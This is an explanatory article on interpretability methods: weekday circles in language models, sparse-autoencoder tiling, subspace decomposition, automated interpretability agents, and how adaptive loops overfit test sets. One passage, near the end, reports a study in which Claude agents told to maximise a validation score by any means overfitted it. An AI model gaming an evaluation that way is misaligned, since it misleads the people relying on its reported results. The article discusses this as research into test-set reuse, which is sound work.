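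To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of existing dictionaries by the similarity of their directions. The latents for Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions, but they fall in the same group because a chain of neighbouring days links them. The researchers then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and scored the results. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, days ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. They had already spotted these three by eye, so the ranking shows that the scores pick out known cases. They found few other interpretable examples, and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

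### Using the circle for arithmetic

A circle in the activations could be a by-product that the network never uses. Engels and colleagues tested this with questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly, and GPT-2, which also has the circles, answered only 8 and 10.

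For Mistral and Llama, they fitted a linear map from the five main components of the activation to a circle. They then moved the point on the circle to a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer's activation with one from a question about the other day, so the circle was nearly sufficient for the task. Because the intervention replaced everything else with an average, it doesn't show how much the network relies on the circle when other information is available.

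With only 49 weekday questions, few can be held out to test the fitted circle. A plane found by grouping a dictionary's latents provides a better test, because it was found without using the questions. The researchers measured success by subtracting the new answer's score from the original answer's, so more negative values are better. At layer 8, the dictionary's plane averaged −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When they used the two layer 8 fits at layer 6, the dictionary's plane averaged −2.32, while the direct fit had no useful effect (0.03). The dictionary's plane seems to be less tailored to one layer.

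Later work complicates the claim that the circle is the unit of computation. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study by Feucht and colleagues (2026) which found that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition, so a network can arrange days in a circle without using the circle to add them.

### A ring or seven separate states

If the circle represents time as a continuous quantity, points between two days on the circle should correspond to times between those days. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral. The phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday.

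In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested the arcs directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved the activation along it at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. They also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28 and found seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier work had found smooth changes in behaviour along the same kind of curve, but it moved the activation at layer 28, where little computation is left to sharpen the difference between days.

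They then looked for something the arcs might represent. Sentences such as *It was 9 pm on Monday* shifted the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large movement along a separate time-of-day direction changed it by one to two hours.

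Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the arcs between days either. As the wording changed from "always on Monday" to an even split between two days, the activation moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the ring, not around the ring towards the other day. Its distance from the centre fell by 21–27%.

For ordinary text, the researchers took 49,678 short web excerpts ending in a weekday, used a third of them to find the weekday plane and examined the rest. The points for any one day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their centre, so many fell between days. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven clear clusters appeared, because the preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together.

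This is good evidence against reading the arcs as times of day. The sensitivity result is weaker, because part of it came from changes in the scores of the weekday words. Removing those words left a smaller version of the pattern. Weekdays are also an easy case for finding separate states, since people name only seven of them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that moving between average activations for different temperatures or colours changed a model's descriptions smoothly. They use "manifold" to mean a curved, low-dimensional shape on which activations seem to lie.

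### Tiling a curve with latents

A common reply to these findings is that ordinary latents can cover a curve well enough. Suppose the points fill the whole circle evenly and a dictionary has $n$ latents spaced around it, with only the nearest active. If each latent takes its best value, the share of variance left over is

$$\frac12 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n}$$

Seven latents leave 6.4% unexplained, 14 leave 1.7% and 28 leave 0.4%. A researcher who wants to reconstruct activations or detect Wednesdays may therefore not need a two-dimensional feature. Since there are seven spokes, one latent per day is even a fairly natural description.

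Tiling works less well for other purposes. To move an activation from one temperature to another, a researcher has to turn one latent down while turning the next one up, because raising a single latent pushes the activation off the curve. A description such as "temperatures around 20 degrees" also leaves out the scale to which the latent belongs.

Bhalla and colleagues contrast tiling with what they call capture, in which a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole curve and is active at every point on it. They tested dictionaries with 512 latents on artificial mixtures of known shapes in 128 dimensions. Capture was best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, the dictionary split shapes among unrelated latents, and with more, many redundant latents responded to each point. In language models, they found that dictionaries mostly produce a fragmented mix of capture and tiling,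 which they call dilution.

They also suggest that tiling explains why dictionaries trained with different seeds disagree, since two sets of tiles can cover the same curve equally well. On a circle, this effect would be too small to explain the disagreement. If two dictionaries each have seven evenly spaced latents, every latent in one is within 25.7 degrees of a latent in the other, which is a cosine of at least 0.90. Paulo and Belrose counted latents as unmatched only when the cosine was below 0.7. Higher-dimensional surfaces leave more room for disagreement.

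Tiling can also use up latents that would otherwise represent missing features. Suppose a circle of radius 4 is present on 1% of tokens. Going from 14 to 28 latents removes about 0.002 of squared error per token, or 0.00014 for each new latent. A latent for a separate feature that has a value of 4 and appears on one token in a million would remove only 0.000016. Splitting the circle further would therefore reduce the error more than representing the rare feature, even when the circle is already reconstructed almost perfectly. A wider dictionary can add many latents without representing the rare variable a researcher is looking for.

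To find latents that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues recorded which ones were on or off and fitted an Ising model, a method from physics that estimates how strongly each pair is coupled, positively or negatively. Latents that jointly span a shape tend to be active together, while those that tile it tend to be active in place of one another. On the artificial data, the resulting groups matched the true shapes. Latents that are rarely active together don't necessarily tile a curve, since separate features can also be mutually exclusive.

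### Dividing the space into groups

A researcher can look for whole subspaces without first training a dictionary. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) observe that many features exclude one another. For example, a sentence's subject can't be both Alice and Bob, and a date has only one weekday. They propose that networks store each group of mutually exclusive features in its own subspace, perpendicular to the subspaces for other groups.

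One method rotates the activation space and divides the new coordinates into blocks. It adjusts the rotation so that, within each block, every activation is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour. Suppose one plane holds the seven weekdays, another holds the twelve months, and there are 84 texts, one for each combination. In the weekday plane, every text shares its exact position with 11 others. If a block instead combines one axis from each plane, the texts can occupy up to 84 positions, and nearest neighbours are further apart. Separating weekdays from months therefore gives shorter distances. If two blocks still have high mutual information, the method merges them.

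In a toy network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, the method separated the groups almost perfectly. For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used circuits that earlier researchers had worked out. They exchanged one block at a time between texts that differed in a known variable, such as the previous token, and measured how concentrated the effect was in a single block. On a scale where 0 means the effect is spread evenly and values near 1 mean it is concentrated in one block, their method averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.56 for the best baseline and 0.21 for a random rotation.

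The known circuits were not used to fit the blocks, so this is a better test than reconstruction on new tokens. But the scores vary, and before adjusting for the blocks' size or variance, the best baseline gave more concentrated effects in two of the five tests. The blocks also have to be perpendicular, so they can't outnumber the dimensions of the activation. If two groups of features overlap because there are too few dimensions to keep them apart, perpendicular blocks can't separate them completely.

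### Structure across neighbouring tokens

All the methods so far treat each token's activation separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that the standard SAE objective does too. It sums each token's reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, which amounts to assuming that latents at one position are unrelated to those at the next.

A latent for quoted speech, for example, adds to the sparsity penalty on every quoted token. But if quotations cover 10% of tokens in stretches that average 20, the variable switches on only about five times in every 1,000 tokens. If each stretch is equally likely to end at any token, the variable's value at the previous token predicts about 89% of the variance in its current value. A penalty applied only to changes in the variable would be much smaller for quoted speech.

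In two language models, Lubana and colleagues found that up to 80% of the variance in an activation lay in the space spanned by the 500 activations before it. Chance explains some of that, since 500 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions would account for 22% of the variance in pure noise. They also found that activations later in a text varied in more independent directions, which conflicts with the assumption behind standard SAEs that about the same number of latents is needed throughout.

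Their alternative, temporal feature analysis, divides each activation into two perpendicular parts. A learned attention mechanism predicts one part from earlier tokens, and a sparse code describes the other, which contains the new information. Lubana and colleagues report that the predictable part separated stories into events and correctly handled garden-path sentences, which mislead readers at first (*The old man the boats*), and that existing SAEs did poorly on both.

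Those comparisons use texts chosen for their structure over time, so they support the claim that the method is useful more strongly than the claim that ordinary SAEs miss a particular variable. An SAE can still have a latent that stays on throughout a quotation, because attention has already brought the information into each token's activation. The independence assumption only makes an SAE less likely to learn such a latent. A direct test of a posited variable $u$ would be to fit a model that predicts $u$ from earlier tokens in some documents, then score its predictions on new documents. The null model would make its predictions from the earlier tokens of a different document.

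### Features that interact

Structure can also arise from how features combine within one token. Suppose that quotation and questions each have their own direction, and that a question inside a quotation adds a third direction $w$:

$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_1 f_2\, w$$

A dictionary with latents only for quotations and questions leaves the term for quoted questions in the residual. A third latent for quoted questions would remove that term, but so would a rule that multiplies the values of the two existing latents.

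In *Feature Integration Spaces* (AAAI, 2026), Claflin tried the second approach on a language model with 3 billion parameters. He trained an SAE, then fitted a model to predict the SAE's residual from its latents' values, using a linear part and a part based on products of pairs of those values. This reduced the error on validation data by 23%, from 0.367 to 0.281.

Claflin takes this as evidence that networks encode combinations of features as well as individual features, but the linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction. The linear part can reduce the error without representing any interaction, by adjusting latents whose values or directions are slightly wrong. A version with all parts trained together reduced the error by 41%, and its correction was also largely linear. When Claflin replaced the model's activations with the reconstruction, the linear part alone reduced the distortion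 of the model's predictions by 50.9%, and adding products increased the reduction only to 51.9%.

He also intervened on one of 7,500 secondary latents trained on the interaction model, choosing the one that responded most strongly to combinations of formality and emotion. The intervention affected words differently across the four combinations of formal or casual and emotional or neutral language (interaction p = 0.027). This is weak support because it comes from a single latent picked for its extreme response. A stronger test would fix the pair of features in advance and compare their product with one additional latent on new documents. If quoted questions varied in strength, the product would predict how far the residual moves for each combination of the two values, including combinations absent from the fitting data.

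## Choosing what to look for next

A variable can fail any of these tests even if it is real, so a researcher has to work out why it failed before choosing the next step.

| Outcome | What it suggests | What else could cause it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on new documents | The fit relied on accidents of the first documents | Too few independent documents to detect a weak or rare variable | Drop it, or test more documents if the result is very uncertain |
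| Holds in one domain only | It tracks a genre or topic | The dictionary fits the other domain badly | Compare the error in both domains, then add data or revise the claim |
| Recurs, but its description fails | The name is wrong | The judge makes mistakes, or other latents switch this one off | Write a new description and test it on new texts |
| Matches the null model | The text or the method produces it without any training | The null model keeps the same information, or there were too few null runs | Drop the claim that the network learned it, or test a harder property |
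| Changes with the seed | It is an artefact of one run | The dictionary is too small, or several latents divide up one curved shape | Try a wider dictionary or a multidimensional form |
| Predicts, but has no effect under intervention | The network doesn't use it for this task | A backup takes over, or the direction or layer is wrong | Try other tasks, and intervene at several layers |
| Passes and leaves structure behind | There is at least one more variable | The variable's values are slightly wrong, or it needs more dimensions | Refit all the parts together, then decide whether to continue |

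Suppose the quoted-speech variable works in novels but fails in court transcripts. If the FVU is also much higher in the transcripts, the researcher could train a second dictionary on the transcripts' residuals, as SAE Boost does, and test again. If the FVU is about the same in both, the variable probably tracks something about fiction.

A result that changes with the seed can also reveal the form of a variable. If one run finds "closeness to Monday" and another finds "closeness to Thursday", the researcher can fit the plane that contains both and test it as a single feature. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that even a stable result doesn't validate a feature's meaning.

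Some tests are more useful when a variable fails and others when it passes. Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance of being real. On new documents, 90% of real variables pass, but so do 40% of false ones, because a frozen dictionary produces the same errors again. Passing raises the chance to 49%, while failing lowers it to 7%. Now suppose that 60% of real variables and 5% of false ones pass an intervention test. Passing that test instead would raise the chance from 30% to 84%, but failing would only lower it to 15%. It makes sense to test on new documents first, to eliminate candidates with little effort, and then use interventions to confirm those that remain.

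### An agent that revises descriptions

Language models can now run the whole cycle. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) presents InterpAgent, which starts from a description of a latent based on the texts that activate it most strongly. InterpAgent writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the network and records the latent's values. It scores the description in seven ways, including detection accuracy, the difference in activation between the two groups, and a language model's rating. It then revises the description in light of the weakest scores and tests again.

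One Gemma 2 latent was originally described as "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revisions added that the texts were in informal French. Texts written for the best revision activated the latent 2.5 standard deviations more than their controls did, while texts written for the original description produced no difference.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran up to four rounds of revision on each latent and checked which version had the best average rank across the seven scores:

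| Model running the loop | Latents | Original ranked first | A revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They conclude that revision consistently beats the original, but they compare the original with four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to 80%. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first about twice as often as any single revision. If the revisions were near copies of one another, their scores would rise and fall together, and a revision would rank first less than 80% of the time by chance. A fairer test would compare only the original and the final revision, on new texts.

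The scores are also noisy. Detection uses five active and five inactive examples, so the French latent's scores of 1.00 for the best revision and 0.89 for the original differ by one example. Another revision of the same description ranked above the original even though its supposedly activating texts activated the latent less than its controls did. The fuzzing score has the more basic problem that it could reward vague descriptions. As the paper defines it, the system highlights random tokens and credits the description when a judge agrees that they caused the activation.

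The paper doesn't describe a held-out set of texts for a final test. The loop uses the same scores to guide each revision and to decide whether to select it. The agent writes new texts as it goes, which is better than reusing one fixed list, but its own examples may be an easy test of its descriptions. With GPT-4o mini, the loop cost about $0.006 per latent, so a separate final test would be affordable.

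*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested its descriptions more strictly. Two language models each wrote descriptions using one set of articles and tested the other's descriptions on separate articles. The harder inactive examples were passages that activated a different latent with a similar direction.

### Agents that explain circuits

A month after InterpAgent, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on networks whose workings were already known. It used 84 small circuits with 163 components, built from short programs for tasks like counting or sorting. A circuit is a set of attention heads and MLPs that together perform a task. The agent received the circuit and some examples of its inputs and outputs, but not the program.

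The HyVE system handles one component at a time. It observes the component's activations, proposes a role for it, and writes code for an intervention that could refute the proposal. If the result refutes it, HyVE tries again, up to three times. One circuit it studied calculated the fraction of tokens so far that were the letter *x*. HyVE proposed that an MLP detected *x*, then swapped that MLP's activations between *x* and other tokens. The output changed as if the tokens themselves had been swapped.

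| Model running HyVE | Role category correct | Role description (0–1) | Circuit's task correct | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always guessing the most common of the five role categories would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best model got only a little over half of the credit.

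The three strongest models usually proposed roles that fit their observations, and most of their problems came later. GPT-5.4 designed the best interventions, but almost half of its code runs failed. In a circuit that flags spam words, part of an agent's hypothesis was that an MLP combined information from earlier tokens, but its planned intervention didn't test that part. After three unsuccessful attempts, HyVE keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, so a refuted hypothesis can end up in the final answer.

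Removing the validation stage reduced accuracy in identifying the circuit's task by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. However, an agent can answer correctly without testing its answer. On 31 of the circuits, the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model, but it intervened in only 15 cases. In four others, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

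Khan and colleagues hid the correct roles from the agent, so it couldn't adapt its revisions to the final scores. This makes their evaluation much cleaner than InterpAgent's. The agent's own verdicts are less independent, because it designs each intervention after seeing the component's behaviour and sets no inputs aside for a final check. Researchers studying an ordinary language model have no known correct roles to compare with, so they may have to rely on those verdicts alone.

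HyVE was also tested on a ten-component circuit for addition in Llama-3-8B, with reference roles based on interventions. Claude described eight components correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini only one, although Gemini had written the best descriptions on the small circuits. Gemini often treated information that could be read from a component as information the network used.

Published circuits make poor tests because the agent may remember them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a similar agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six published circuit analyses. It did about as well as a single pass over a fixed set of experimental results. Claude could also list the parts of one famous circuit and their roles from memory. To check whether the agent was using the evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled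 ones. Accuracy dropped substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory can't fully explain the agent's performance. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the agent was relying on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the shuffled results.

### How the loop spoils its own test set

Suppose an agent tests 100 worthless descriptions on the same 100 cases, half of them active and half inactive. Their scores will average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best description will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or 62–63%, but on new cases it would score about 50%.

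A multiple-comparison correction can handle this if the researcher fixed all 100 descriptions in advance, but not if an agent uses the scores to build something new. Suppose the agent reverses every description that scored below 50% and lets all 100 vote on each case. Each description is now right on about 54% of the cases used for scoring, and the majority vote is right on about 79%. On new cases, the vote is still no better than chance. An agent could do something similar by writing "quoted speech, except in headlines, and also song titles", adding each clause because it raised the score.

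*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 10,000 random variables and random labels. The researchers used 10,000 cases for training and another 10,000 as a holdout set, then selected 500 variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both. A classifier built from these variables was over 63% accurate on both sets, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data.

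Stopping when a score is high enough has the same effect. InterpAgent's instructions set a target of 80% accuracy on 24 texts. A description that is right 70% of the time has an 11% chance of reaching this target by luck. Over three rounds without any real improvement, the chance of reaching it at least once is about 30%.

Information can also pass from one variable to the next. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that turns successful revisions into reusable skills for interpreting later features. If those features are tested on the same texts, their tests aren't fully independent of the earlier ones.

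In practice, repeated use of a test set often does less damage than these examples suggest. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets and found little overfitting in ordinary use. When they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better than the score on a separate holdout set. But their validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and an interpretability agent that uses 10 or 24 has far less protection against overfitting.

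### Keeping a test set honest

The amount of data required depends on how much the loop has learned about the test set. Suppose that what leaked could have led to at most $N$ different final descriptions. If each document gives a score between 0 and 1, and the documents are independent, the average is within $\epsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the number of documents is at least

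$$n = \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

A single test of a finished description ($N = 1$) needs about 185 documents to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Each yes-or-no answer that leaks doubles $N$ and adds about 35 documents. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the researcher should average the scores within each document first.

The simplest remedy is the sealed final set described earlier. Another is to collect fresh documents for every round, which is often practical because text is plentiful. The agent can then read all its mistakes after each test, since those documents won't be used to test it again.

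Bertran and colleagues tested a third option, based on earlier work by Blum and Hardt, in which the agent learns only whether each attempt beats the best one so far. This yes-or-no feedback worked at least as well as full numerical scores. An interpretability agent using this method would read mistakes only on training documents and get a yes or no from the validation set.

Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, for researchers who need numerical answers. It works as follows:

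1. The researcher submits a description, and the method calculates its average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, the method returns the training average.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

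If a description scores 0.74 in training and 0.72 on the holdout set, the method returns 0.74, which the researcher already knew. If the holdout score is 0.61, the method might return 0.62, and the researcher learns that the description was overfitted. The method also adds noise to the threshold, so the researcher can't work out the exact holdout score by submitting many similar descriptions. In the experiment with random labels, the method prevented the false 63% result.

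The table compares the remedies for 100 tests, with the same error and confidence as before:

| Remedy | Independent documents needed | What the loop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed final set | 185 | Nothing until the end |
| One-bit answers, at most 10 improvements | About 1,700 | Whether each attempt is the best so far |
| Final description of at most 32 tokens | About 19,000 | Anything |
| Fresh documents for each test | About 41,500 | Anything, after each test |
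| Thresholdout, budget of 10 | About 14 million | The training average or a noisy holdout average |

The 32-token figure assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a fixed judge and a latent chosen in advance. It is finite because the number of short descriptions is limited, however the agent arrived at one. The Thresholdout figure comes from a worst-case proof. Dwork and colleagues used far less noise and data in their experiment, and *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives other bounds for the method. Still, for a researcher with plenty of text and a modest number of tests, a sealed set or fresh documents are simpler and come with stronger guarantees.

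None of these remedies catches an error that recurs on every document, such as "dog of another breed".

### When to stop

Some structure is almost always left. In the boosting experiment by Gadgil and colleagues, each round removed about a third of the remaining error on average, with no obvious place to stop. A researcher therefore needs a rule for deciding whether the next variable is worth adding.

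A candidate variable's predictive gain on new documents should exceed what the same search finds in a null model. In the earlier example, quoted speech had a variance of 1.44, while a search through 10,000 samples of pure noise would find a direction with an apparent variance of about 0.018. Another candidate with an apparent variance of 0.015 would fall below that, so there would be no reason to posit it.

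A new variable should also remove enough variance to justify the complexity it adds. Suppose that allowing 100 active latents per token instead of 80 lowers the residual variance from 20 to 18, or by 0.1 for each additional latent. The quoted-speech variable is active on a tenth of tokens, so it adds an average of only 0.1 active latents per token. It removes 1.44 of the variance, while allowing 0.1 more ordinary latents per token would remove about 0.01. A variable that is active on every token and removes 0.08 would do worse than one more ordinary latent.

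A variable's causal effect can override both considerations. In the J-space experiments, a small share of a concept's variance accounted for most of its effect on the output, so a small predictive gain isn't enough reason to drop a variable that changes what the network does. A variable with a large predictive gain but no effect, even after a search for backups, may still help describe activations, but it doesn't belong in an explanation of how the network produces its output.

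A rule based on average gain will also nearly always reject a feature that appears on one token in a million. A researcher whose question concerns rare inputs should measure the gain and the causal effect on those inputs.

The researcher should set the thresholds before looking at the results, because deciding when to stop also uses up test data. *MAGNET* (2026) describes an automated system for developing models that uses one evaluation set to find errors, choose the best version and decide when to stop. The paper warns that this risks overfitting and recommends a separate test set for the final report. For quoted speech, a workable plan would be to stop after two candidates in a row fail to beat the null model or change the network's predictions, then open the sealed documents once to test the variables that remain.
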